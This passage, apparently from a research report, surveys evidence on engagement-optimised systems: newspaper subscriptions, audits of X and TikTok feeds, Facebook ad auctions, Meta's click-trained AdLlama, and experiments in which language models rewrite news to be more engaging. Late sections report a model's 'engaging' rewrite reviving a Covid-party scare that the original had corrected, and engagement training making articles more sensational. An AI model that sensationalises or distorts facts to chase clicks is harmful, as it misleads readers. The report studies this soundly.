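Yan and Miller estimate that each additional click loses $6.72 in subscription revenue, assuming that a subscriber is worth $420, and brings in one to three cents in advertising. The measured fall of 0.24 points implies a loss of about $1 per home reader per week, still far more than the advertising gain. But this assumes that every missing subscription is lost for good. When they added up the effects of a click over three weeks, the results were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so some readers may only have postponed subscribing.

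This newspaper's readers probably valued its credibility, so a penalty for heated content makes sense. That would match the experiments in which people looking for credible news distrusted negative headlines. A partisan outlet's subscribers might react differently. Yan and Miller also found little sign that readers preferred articles from their own side. When the newspaper published more articles from the opposite side, people read more of them, although the increase was concentrated among those whose reading was already balanced. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model depends on the assumption that readers prefer news that confirms their views, which may therefore describe how people choose between newspapers better than how they choose between articles in one newspaper.

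Us-versus-them content may therefore become more or less common depending on which commercial metric is optimized. The evidence that its effect reverses between clicks and subscriptions comes from one newspaper, mainly during two weeks of an election, and jacket sales may not behave like subscriptions. But this evidence is enough to show that a rise in clicks isn't a reliable sign of a rise in conversions.

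Switching the target to conversions may not be enough either. In Yan and Miller's uncorrected data, people who clicked on more polarizing articles were also more likely to subscribe. Yan and Miller found a negative effect only when they used the election as an instrumental variable. A model trained on ordinary customer records could therefore associate divisive content with subscriptions even where that content deters people from subscribing. To measure the effect, the company would have to vary the content at random and wait for enough people to pay.

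## What engagement-ranked feeds amplify

Click and share counts measure how people react to the posts they see, but on social media, software chooses those posts. To *audit* that choice, researchers record what a platform shows its users and compare it with what another rule would have shown them. If hostile posts attract more engagement, a feed ranked by predicted engagement should contain more of them than a feed that ignores engagement.

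### Choosing a baseline

Whether a ranked feed amplifies political content depends on the baseline researchers compare it with. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts. One belongs to a political campaign and posts 40 times a day, while the other 49 post once a day each. The campaign writes about 45% of the new posts but is only 2% of the accounts. If a ranked feed gives it 20% of the space, the feed shows the campaign less than half as often as a chronological feed would, but ten times as often as a feed that gave every account equal space. Two accurate audits could therefore disagree about whether the platform amplifies or suppresses politics.

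Researchers often use a *reverse-chronological* baseline, a feed of the newest posts from accounts the user follows. This helps separate the software's influence from the user's own choices, since someone who follows angry people will see angry posts under almost any rule. On YouTube, for example, studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, after many people had earlier suspected that the site's recommendations led them there.

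Ranking has usually influenced even the newest posts. People tend to follow accounts that a ranked feed has shown them, and writers may learn to post what it promotes. An audit therefore measures what ranking adds to the current supply of posts, but not any effect ranking has already had on that supply.

### Twitter's ranking against the newest tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, used this baseline to audit Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded and hid the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They then asked participants about every tweet, in random order. Many people took part more than once, which produced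 1,730 pairs of feeds. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

The differences below are in standard deviations (SD). One SD is roughly the typical amount by which a user's chronological feed differed from the average user's. The ranked feed was 0.47 SD higher in expressed anger and 0.24 SD higher in both partisanship and out-group hostility. Partisanship meant distance from the centre on a scale from far left to far right. A tweet counted as hostile if the participant thought it expressed anger, frustration or hostility toward someone on the other side, so the category includes fairly mild complaints.

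According to the supplement to Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint, tweets scored zero for partisanship and hostility if participants did not consider them political. The average scores could therefore be higher for the ranked feed simply because it contained more political tweets. However, the percentages for political tweets alone, given in an earlier version of the paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, also differ between feeds.

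| Share of political tweets that | Newest tweets | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| expressed out-group hostility | 38% | 46% |
| came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| came from the opposing side | 11% | 16% |

The political tweets that Twitter selected were angrier and more hostile than the newest ones, and more of them came from the opposing side. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, in which readers want to see their beliefs confirmed, would not predict the increase in tweets from the opposing side.

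For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than the newest ones (0.06 SD), but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower. This may be partly because the ranked feed showed more tweets from the other side, whether or not they were hostile. Even so, Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

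The ranked tweets made participants feel worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). Participants reported these reactions immediately after reading each tweet, so the audit cannot show whether the tweets had a lasting effect on anyone's views. To find out, researchers have to give people different feeds and survey them weeks later.

About 77% of the participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and they were younger than Twitter users in general, but the increases in partisanship and hostility were significant for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets and got similar results, so the findings do not depend only on how participants judged their opponents' tone. The extension did not collect advertisements, so the audit can't show how Twitter would have treated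 the jacket shop's ads.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could rank posts by *stated preferences*, or what users say they want to see, instead of inferring this from their clicks. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the answers they had collected. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. Each person's new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly 20 they had rated, with ties broken at random. The new feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

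Almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing the other side's tweets. Participants saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many attacks on their opponents. Their feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold. But the test may exaggerate this risk, because Twitter's ranking supplied about half of the available tweets. Participants might have accepted civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them.

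Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and did not show people more tweets from their own side. It satisfied stated preferences just as well as before, because the change affected only tweets with equal scores.

Asking about one tweet at a time may also miss part of what people want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults considered the balance of perspectives across a whole feed instead of judging each post separately. Someone might reject every opposing tweet individually and still dislike a feed that has none. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feed should promote. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement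 ranking, which suggests that engagement is a poor proxy for this kind of preference as well.

Platforms already use some survey answers in ranking, but these are much rarer than clicks and harder to predict. Companies that sell advertising may also worry that ranking by surveys would reduce viewing time. Milli and colleagues point to some evidence against a large loss. Specialists from seven platforms agreed that using surveys in ranking can improve user retention, and an experiment that moved hostile posts lower in Twitter feeds did not reduce liking and sharing.

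### Angry replies as engagement

One reason why a ranked feed might show people posts they don't want is that it counts objections as engagement. A simplified version of the score that X gives a post is

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(repost) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

where each P is the predicted probability that this user will react in that way, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

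Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. Both chances are 1% for a post by a politician they dislike. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.127 and the politician's post scores 0.28, so the politician's post ranks higher even though the user is ten times less likely to like it. The score treats angry and friendly replies the same, so if the user replies to object, the software will predict more replies to similar posts and rank those higher too.

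Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for signs of this loop in the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants answered questions about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then measured which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed, counting only posts from accounts the user followed.

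They then used a rank correlation to measure how closely different sets of posts matched each person's values. This runs from −1, when two rankings are opposites, to 1, when they are identical. Posts from the accounts people followed had a correlation of 0.30 with their values, with no difference between the parties.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
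| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts X amplified, repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |

Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, and only their replies did not. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) is therefore too broad in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

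The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. Replies were 6.8% of reactions, and the researchers had value labels for only 961 reactions by 149 people, which implies about 65 replies. Participants also made these replies in the 24 hours after the researchers recorded their feeds, so the replies could not have shaped those feeds. However, people may have been replying similarly for months. Epstein and colleagues describe the loop as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test.

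Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported part of it. He said that the software's reply predictions had been the largest source of "ragebait", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He added that X had recently boosted these predictions 15-fold for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Outsiders can't easily check the size of that fall, but the change means that the 2024 findings may not describe X's current feed.

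Epstein gave 404 Media two possible reasons why the mismatch was larger for Democrats. X may have more right-wing content, which would give Democrats more to object to, or Democrats may be more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with. The first explanation fits the finding that the posts with the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better. The researchers favour the second in *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, an article for a general audience in Fast Company Middle East, but with so few replies, the data can hardly show which is right.

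Democrats' larger mismatch may also have a simpler explanation. X was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. The paper describes one estimate of amplification for each value, which it compares with each person's own ranking. If X promoted the same values to everyone, Democrats would have a larger mismatch because they rank those values lower on average, even if X learned nothing from any individual's angry replies.

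### More divisive, or better for one party

A feed can become more divisive without shifting toward either party, as when attacks on Democrats and attacks on Republicans both rise from 10% of posts to 15%. It can also shift toward one party without becoming more hostile, if friendly posts about that party replace friendly posts about the other. The Twitter audit measured partisanship without regard to direction, so it mainly concerns divisiveness. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied shifts toward one party in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

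Ibrahim and colleagues compared dummy TikTok accounts that behaved alike except for the party whose videos they watched first. A list of the newest posts from followed accounts would be a poor baseline because TikTok's main feed comes almost entirely from recommendations. Every week from late April to early November 2024, they set up 21 phones with new accounts and faked locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Three accounts a week skipped the partisan videos.

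*Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* covers 323 of the 567 runs the researchers attempted. Lost connections and TikTok's bot detection spoiled many of the others. The accounts in those 323 runs watched more than 280,000 recommended videos. About a quarter had English transcripts, which three language models classified by majority vote. The researchers checked this method against human judgements.

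Republican accounts on TikTok received about 11.5% more content favouring their own party than Democratic accounts received favouring theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the opposing party than Republican accounts did. Most of this second difference came from attack videos. Democratic accounts received videos attacking Democrats 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts received videos attacking Republicans 5.8% of the time. Videos praising the opposing party were rare for both groups, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican ones.

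Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain the gap. They built 48 models that recommended videos using only publicly visible counts, such as likes, comments, plays and followers. The skew toward Republicans was considerably larger than these models predicted. This is evidence against the idea that Republican videos were recommended more just because they had more likes and views, but it does not rule out engagement optimization. Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok's software predicts how long a user will watch each video, and outsiders can't see those predictions. If people watched anti-Democratic videos for longer, ranking by viewing time could produce a skew that likes and comments do not explain.

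The skew could also have come from the videos that the accounts watched on the first day. The researchers matched the parties' channels by followers and likes, but 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok might treat people who watch officeholders as interested in politics generally and show them both sides, while showing fans of independent creators more videos like those they already watch. Creators may also have uploaded more attacks on Democrats, who held the presidency at the time. The audit cannot distinguish these explanations from a ranking rule that favours one party.

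The TikTok study also does not establish that the platform's ranking favours hostility. Both groups of accounts saw more videos attacking the opposing party than praising their own, but the researchers did not know how many of each kind people had uploaded. Attack videos had more views and likes in total, but engagement per view was similar for both kinds, and supportive videos drew more comments per view. The Twitter audit is better evidence that ranking increases hostility, because it compared two selections of tweets for the same person at the same moment.

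The direction of party skew seems to vary by platform. In 2023, the team that later audited TikTok found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's recommendations. On X, the ranked feed showed more conservative and activist posts and gave less prominence to traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia (2026). These platforms all rely heavily on predicted engagement but seem to skew differently, so there is little reason to expect such ranking to favour the same party everywhere. The direction probably depends on who uses a platform, what they post and which reactions the company weights most.

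An audit of recommendations also can't establish a motive, and Ibrahim and colleagues say that they cannot tell deliberate design from an unplanned result. Bier, however, said that X was "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". The company therefore knew about this effect by the time it changed the weights, though Bier did not say how long it had known.

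## How advertising systems pick audiences and words

The Twitter audit left out advertisements. Platforms also select these by predicting people's reactions, but they take price into account too. An advertiser picks a *target audience*, such as adults in Ohio, and usually can't afford to reach all of them. The platform decides which of them see the ad, a step known as *ad delivery*.

### The auction

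When there is room for an ad on someone's screen, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that person. A relevant ad can beat one with a higher bid. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) quotes Facebook telling advertisers that "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions". Facebook judged relevance partly by the estimated chance that the person would engage with the ad or convert, and partly by the ad's quality, including feedback from people who hid it.

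An ad's strength in the auction, leaving quality aside, is roughly the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a response. Suppose the jacket shop bids $1 per click and targets equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. The platform predicts that 1% of each group will click on the version about stitching, which makes it worth $10 per 1,000 views. For the version that blames the Democrats, it predicts 1.75% among Republicans, worth $17.50, and 0.25% among Democrats, worth $2.50. If rival ads are worth $8 per 1,000 views, the stitching version wins in both groups and the partisan one wins only among Republicans. To show the partisan version to Democrats, the shop would have to bid more than $3.20 per click, compared with about 46 cents for Republicans. In real auctions, the value of rival ads varies from person to person, so the skew would be less complete.

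### Ads for Trump and Sanders

Ali and colleagues spent over $13,000 on Facebook ads to measure the skew, mostly using copies of real ads from the Trump and Sanders campaigns. Facebook reported viewers' regions but not their party, so the researchers uploaded lists of North Carolina voters with Democrats from one set of regions and Republicans from the other. This let them tell a viewer's party from their region. They also made lists with the regions swapped.

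The ads ran at the same time, with the same budgets and lists. In the version that Ali and colleagues published in 2021, the Sanders ad's audience was 69% Democratic and the Trump ad's was 39%. In the 2019 version, the audience for a neutral ad encouraging people to vote was 47% Democratic.

Viewers' reactions might have caused this skew in delivery, if Democrats who saw the Sanders ad liked it and the software then showed it to more Democrats. To test this, the researchers made ads that looked identical to users, with an American flag and a call to register to vote. Anyone who clicked went to a government website, but Facebook's software, which inspects the page behind each ad, received content from either the Trump or the Sanders campaign. Facebook still showed each ad more to the side that matched the hidden page, and reaching the first 1,000 people on the other side cost 1.4 times as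 much. Facebook was therefore predicting relevance partly from the page's content.

A larger test ran for seven days, with audiences of more than 30,000 liberals and 30,000 conservatives, and showed each person an ad at most once. Among conservatives, the Trump ad reached 21,792 people and the Sanders ad 17,964. Each additional person cost more to reach than the last, so a fair comparison looks at the price of reaching the same number of people. For the same number, the ad that didn't match the audience's politics cost between 2 and 3.5 times as much as the ad that did.

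The researchers found no significant difference between the two ads when they used lists of campaign donors instead of registered voters. They suggest that Facebook may not have known enough about these users, though that is a little surprising for people who had donated to a candidate. The skew also tended to be smaller when the audience had more than 10,000 daily users, so a large national campaign might see less of it.

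These ads were political, but Facebook could have produced the skew without a political goal. Ali and colleagues infer that it came from the company's commercial interest in showing relevant ads, which keeps users on the platform and helps advertisers get results. The ads sent to the voter lists were set to win clicks, but most of the others were set to reach as many people as possible and were paid for per view, so Facebook had no direct financial reason to favor people likely to click. The skew appeared anyway, so Facebook may have been applying its relevance predictions whatever the advertiser asked for.

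Ads for campaign merchandise, the closest thing in the study to ordinary product ads, were also skewed. A jacket ad that attacks Democrats would give the software similar cues, but Ali and colleagues did not test an ad from a seller with no connection to politics.

### Smaller gaps in later audits

Two European field tests found much smaller price differences. For *The Cost of Reach*, researchers worked with three Dutch parties to place 135 identical ads from the parties' official accounts during the 2022 municipal elections. Parties did not always pay less to reach audiences that suited them, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues repeated the test for *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms?*, using 630 ads from 30 parties in eight countries before the 2024 European elections. A match between a party's voters and the people reached was only weakly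 associated with lower prices.

| Field test | What differed between the ads | Difference in price |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues, real ads | Candidate, text and linked page | Mismatched ad cost 2 to 3.5 times as much |
| Ali and colleagues, disguised ads | Only the page Facebook's software saw | Mismatched ad cost 1.4 times as much |
| *The Cost of Reach* | Only the party's account | One party paid about 9–11% less |
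| Votta and colleagues | Only the party's account | 4% on average within a country, 27% at most |

These results may mean that the software reacts more to what an ad says and links to than to who placed it. If so, partisan wording could skew the audience of an advertiser with no party ties. But the tests also differ in country, year and audience. Trump and Sanders are unusually easy to tell apart. The American researchers chose their audiences by political leaning, while the 2024 European test targeted people interested in politics, people without a university education, or no specific group.

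Studies of real campaigns cover far more ads but can't hold the content constant. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) examined 81,549 ads from the 2021 German election. The far-right AfD got an average of 203 views per euro, compared with 36 for the Greens. The AfD also reached about 13% more men than it had targeted, while the Greens reached more women and fewer men than targeted.

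Part of the gap in views per euro probably has ordinary causes. Green voters, for example, have above-average incomes, which may make them expensive to reach. To account for such factors, the researchers trained a model to predict each ad's views per euro from its targeting and other characteristics. The AfD's ads got only about 2% more views per euro than predicted, while those of the pro-business FDP got 10% more. These results seem to give weak support to the paper's claim that the algorithm favours populists, but they may understate any advantage the AfD had. The model's inputs included the party that published the ad, so its predictions may already reflect much of that advantage. The algorithm's true effect could therefore be well above 2%, but there isn't enough information in the data to determine its size.

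The largest recent audit, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026), analysed over 110,000 ads from the 2024 European elections, none of which explicitly targeted men or women. Men accounted for 54.1% of views overall. After controls for content, competition, country and targeted age groups, the gap between the male and female shares was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist parties. The abstract describes this as a 6-point higher male share, but a gap 6.2 points wider raises the male share by only about 3 points, for example from 54% to 57%. Parties that targeted people by interest might also have reached more men without selecting for gender, so the delivery algorithm may not account for all of this difference.

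Outsiders often struggle to tell whether the advertiser or the platform chose an ad's audience. Jensen (2026), in *Who decides which political ads you see online?*, discusses an analysis of New Zealand's National party, which found that only men had seen 92 of the more than 500 ads it ran in one year. She points out that delivery software can produce skewed audiences without the party's involvement. But an audience with no women looks more like a deliberate setting, since even Sweden's far-right ads, among the most male-skewed in the European data, had an audience that was 29% female.

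Jensen also warns that older studies can't show what Meta's current systems do. Meta now uses a system called Andromeda to narrow tens of millions of possible ads to a few thousand for each user before ranking them. Researchers can no longer repeat the European audits in the same countries, because Meta has stopped accepting political ads in the EU.

### How the audience affects the choice of words

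The jacket shop chose its wording by comparing click-through rates, but this comparison isolates the effect of wording only if each version reached similar people, which is often untrue on Meta's platforms. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch and Moakler (2025) examined 181,890 tests comparing versions of an ad and found that different versions went to different kinds of people. Burtch and Moakler describe this as intentional, because it shows advertisers how each version will perform in practice. But it also means that a version may win because of who saw it.

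In the auction example, suppose the platform shows the partisan version to 9,000 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats. At the predicted rates, it gets about 160 clicks. The stitching version gets 100 clicks from 10,000 views, whatever the mix of Republicans and Democrats. The partisan version would also get 100 if its views were split evenly between the parties, so its entire advantage comes from who the platform showed it to. But the shop would see only that the partisan wording got 60% more clicks, and would ask its language model for more partisan wording. Targeted delivery can therefore make partisan wording profitable even when it appeals to the audience as a whole no more than neutral wording does.

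### Training an ad writer on clicks

Meta's ad-writing model, AdLlama, is the best-documented case of a company training a language model on clicks and giving it to advertisers. Jiang and colleagues used ads that had several human-written texts, keeping the picture, title and targeting the same. They formed about 7 million pairs of texts from the same ad and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the better one. Each text had at least 2,000 views.

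They used these pairs to train a reward model. On pairs it had not seen, it picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jung and An's headline model did much better, but on pairs chosen for their clear differences in clicks. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within a pair to the text. But if the platform showed the two texts in a pair to different audiences, as happened in Burtch and Moakler's tests, the reward model also learned which texts the platform had matched with receptive audiences.

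Meta then used reinforcement learning, with the penalties for length and drift, to train the writing model. This was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Meta had already trained to imitate good rewrites of ads, following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". After a certain point in training, the ads could become repetitive or irrelevant even while the reward model's scores were still rising. The researchers therefore chose which version of the model to keep by checking it against a second reward model, trained on different click data, and a small set of human judgements. Comparing the two reward models' scores could reveal quirks of the first, but not partisan wording that really did attract clicks, because that wording would score well in both.

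The final test ran for 10 weeks from February 2024. Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model it was built from, so the comparison measures the effect of click training rather than of using AI. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13% for the increase. These advertisers also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but no more ads overall.

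Some of the extra clicks may have come from those extra variations, which gave Meta's delivery software more texts to choose from. The experiment randomized access to the model, so it can't separate the effect of having more variations from the effect of better writing. It also doesn't show that advertisers sold more, because it measured clicks, which the researchers note are only a proxy for conversions.

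The study did not measure partisan framing in the ads, and no published study seems to have tested whether training on clicks makes a deployed ad-writing model more partisan. Because the partisan share changes with the covariance between slant and reward, Meta could get a first answer from data it already has by labelling a sample of old ads for slant and checking whether the reward model scores the slanted ones higher. It could also give both models the same advertisers' texts and compare the slant of the ads they write.

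A smaller system shows that training on clicks can change the tone of a message. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the neighbourhood network Nextdoor chose subject lines for its emails. A reward model trained on clicks picked between the opening words of a user's post and a version written by ChatGPT. For a post with a health alert, it chose the user's words, which conveyed more urgency than ChatGPT's summary of the main point. The system raised visits by 1%. The paper reports no measure of political content, and urgency is very different from partisanship, but both can enter a message through the same kind of selection.

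### What limits partisan drift

Many ads leave little room for partisan wording. The largest categories of advertisers in the AdLlama test were retail, professional services, and entertainment and media, and no category covered politics. A model asked to rewrite a restaurant's lunch offer will rarely produce a partisan draft that training could amplify, and the penalty for drift helps keep such drafts rare.

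AdLlama also learned from a single round of past data, all from ads written by people. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, which would let the model find styles that no advertiser had tried. Repeated training of this kind would also allow a small tilt to grow from one round to the next.

The advertiser's judgement is another restraint. Meta's text tool lets advertisers edit or ignore its suggestions and run up to five variations. Advertisers created more variations with AdLlama, which suggests that they liked its writing, though it doesn't show how carefully they read it. Jiang and colleagues propose giving more weight in training to texts that advertisers are likely to select. This would shift any slant in the texts towards business owners' views.

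Review also matters less as more of the process becomes automatic. According to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*, Meta finished introducing a setup that can automate sales, app and lead campaigns from the start in the third quarter of 2025. Jensen writes that the same family of tools can choose audiences, budgets and placements. An advertiser who leaves these choices to the software may still approve the text, but has less reason to notice who sees the ad.

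Companies that care about *brand safety*, keeping a brand away from content that could damage its reputation, have a reason to reject partisan copy even if it gets clicks. A national clothing chain with customers in both parties could lose more from one offensive ad than it gains from a slightly higher click-through rate. But a reward based on clicks doesn't include these losses, so somebody has to notice the problem and intervene. Ad delivery makes that less likely by showing the ad to few people who would object. In the example above, only 1,000 of the 10,000 people who saw the partisan jacket ad were Democrats, so the shop would receive few complaints. A small shop whose customers mostly share the same politics may not mind the ad anyway.

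Platforms' rules on political ads are probably a weaker safeguard, because they were designed for a different problem. Meta requires political advertisers to get authorization and to state in their ads who paid for them. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) describes a test in which researchers posted 477 ads that had nothing to do with elections, shortly before the 2018 US midterms. Google accepted all 239 of its ads. Facebook accepted 99% of the product ads but blocked 10 of its 238 ads under its election policies, and nine of those 10 were for parks or parades. None of the ads was meant to be partisan, so the test doesn't show how often reviewers would miss a slanted one. But the mistakes suggest that Facebook was looking for signs of an election or civic event, which a jacket ad about closed factories might not contain.

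These restraints are probably weakest for sellers whose products already have political associations, such as guns, solar panels or opinion magazines. Their ad copy is more likely to contain some slant before any training, their customers may welcome it, and the delivery software can find more people who welcome it.

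## Language models told or trained to win attention

Meta trained its ad-writing model on real clicks, but the published study did not measure the slant of the ads. Some laboratory studies measure how text changes when a model is told or trained to win over an audience, mostly with other language models as the audience. These studies can show that a model's writing drifts toward divisive or false content, but they are much weaker evidence that real readers would reward the drift.

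### Rewriting the news to be more engaging

Cheng and colleagues tested the simplest method, asking a model for more engaging text. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write two new versions of each of 13,508 widely shared *New York Times* articles from January 2019 to May 2021. They asked for one version that was more engaging and attracted more attention and one with the opposite qualities, without mentioning politics in either request.

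GPT-4o-mini also rated every version from 1 to 10 for how engaging and how polarizing it was, so the engagement scores don't measure actual clicks or reading time. Because the newspaper's articles tend to be neutral or left-leaning, Cheng and colleagues treat the polarization score as effectively a measure of leftward slant.

| Average score out of 10 | Engaging | Polarizing |
|---|---|---|
| Original article | 7.68 | 5.53 |
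| "More engaging" version | 8.99 | 5.89 |
| "Less engaging" version | 3.10 | 3.09 |

The average polarization score rose by only 0.36 points in the more engaging versions, or about 15% of the standard deviation among the original articles. The median rose from 6 to 7, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Asking for a duller article had a much larger effect, lowering the average by 2.4 points.

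In one example from May 2020, the newspaper reported that health officials in Washington State had retracted a claim about parties where people tried to catch the coronavirus on purpose. The original headline said the parties probably hadn't involved intentional spread. GPT-4o-mini's more engaging version began its headline with "The Shocking Rise of 'Covid-19 Parties'" and mentioned the retraction only further down. Cheng and colleagues see this as a political shift because the alarm fits Democrats' arguments for strong government action on public health. But the new version mentions neither Democrats nor Republicans, and its more obvious fault is that it revives the scare the original article was correcting.

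Articles that gained more in engagement also tended to gain more in polarization, by about 0.56 points for each point of engagement, after controlling for topic. Almost every rewritten article scored 9 for engagement, so an article's gain was roughly 9 minus its original score. The 0.56 figure therefore mainly compares articles that started out dull with ones that started out lively, and doesn't show how much polarization rises with each added point of engagement. Dividing the average rise in polarization by the average rise in engagement gives only 0.27.

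The rating procedure may also have inflated the rise. GPT-4o-mini rated each original article by itself, but it rated the two new versions side by side and had to explain which was less polarizing. A lively article may seem more polarizing next to a deliberately flat one. The rise was only 0.36 points, so this contrast could account for much of it.

### Did people agree with the model?

Another problem is that GPT-4o-mini scored both engagement and polarization. If it gives vivid language higher scores on both, the two scores will rise together whatever readers think. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared its scores with human ratings of nearly 1,000 original articles. The model's scores and the human ratings had a correlation of 0.72 for polarization and 0.65 for engagement. People also rated more engaging articles as more polarizing. Each additional point of engagement was associated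 with 0.73 more points of polarization in the human ratings and 1.09 in the model's. Controlling for topic made little difference to either figure.

These human ratings came from a single person, whom the researchers hired and gave a detailed scoring guide. The guide assigns higher polarization scores to articles with heavily charged language or few facts, and higher engagement scores to articles that create a strong emotional connection. An emotional article with little information could therefore score highly on both scales without favouring a party. The agreement between the rater and the model suggests that their scores reflected the same quality, but it may have been sensationalism as much as political slant.

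### Training for two goals at once

Cheng and colleagues then asked whether training could make articles more engaging without making them more partisan. They first trained Llama 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to imitate the more engaging versions that GPT-4o-mini had written. They then used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a writing model on pairs of texts with a known winner and needs no separate reward model.

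The method uses the exponential formula for a trained model's output in reverse. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

How much more likely the model has become to write a text implies the reward for that text. The constant in the reward is the same for every version of an article, so it cancels out when the method compares two versions. Training adjusts the model until its implied rewards predict the known winners as well as possible.

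With only engagement as the goal, the winner of each pair is the more engaging version. To add a second goal, Cheng and colleagues used a weighted sum of two rewards:

w × r_E(y) + (1 − w) × r_P(y)

Here r_E is the reward for being engaging, r_P is the reward for being less polarizing, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that the publisher chooses. If w is one half and one version scores a point higher than another on r_E but a point lower on r_P, the differences cancel and training favors neither. Training still favors a version that is more engaging and no more polarizing. This should push the model toward lively writing that isn't divisive.

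The researchers first trained a copy of the model to prefer the less polarizing version in each pair, then used the reversed formula to calculate r_P from that copy. They trained the final model on pairs labelled for engagement, with a correction for the difference in r_P between the two versions. When the more engaging version was also more polarizing, the correction reduced how strongly the model was trained to prefer it.

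One test article was about coronavirus testing in Washington, where the White House had rapid tests and the Senate did not. The model trained only for engagement called the news "startling" and "chilling" and questioned the integrity of Donald Trump's claims about testing. It also put quotation marks around a version of the newspaper's paraphrase of a historian's criticism of Trump. The model trained for both goals still described the gap as "glaring", but emphasized fairness between the two institutions more. Its article scored 6 for polarization, the same as the original, while the other model's scored 7.

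Four sets of judges compared the two models' articles with the originals. Two were language models from other companies, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other two were the hired rater and a group of American undergraduates.

| Change from the original, in points out of 10 | Engagement only: engaging | Engagement only: polarizing | Both goals: engaging | Both goals: polarizing |
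|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +2.57 | +1.75 | +2.13 | +0.80 |
| Claude | +1.49 | +1.15 | +1.82 | +0.88 |
| Hired rater | +1.39 | +1.89 | +1.31 | +1.42 |
| Students | +0.62 | +0.23 | +0.62 | −0.20 |

By Gemini's ratings, the second goal removed a little over half of the increase in polarization and about a sixth of the gain in engagement. Gemini's average scores, which the paper lists separately, imply smaller increases in polarization of 1.45 and 0.46 points, but the gap between the models is about one point in both sets of figures. Gemini rated all three versions of an article together, so the contrast problem in the first experiment can't explain the rise here. By Claude's and the hired rater's ratings, the second goal removed only about a quarter of the increase in polarization.

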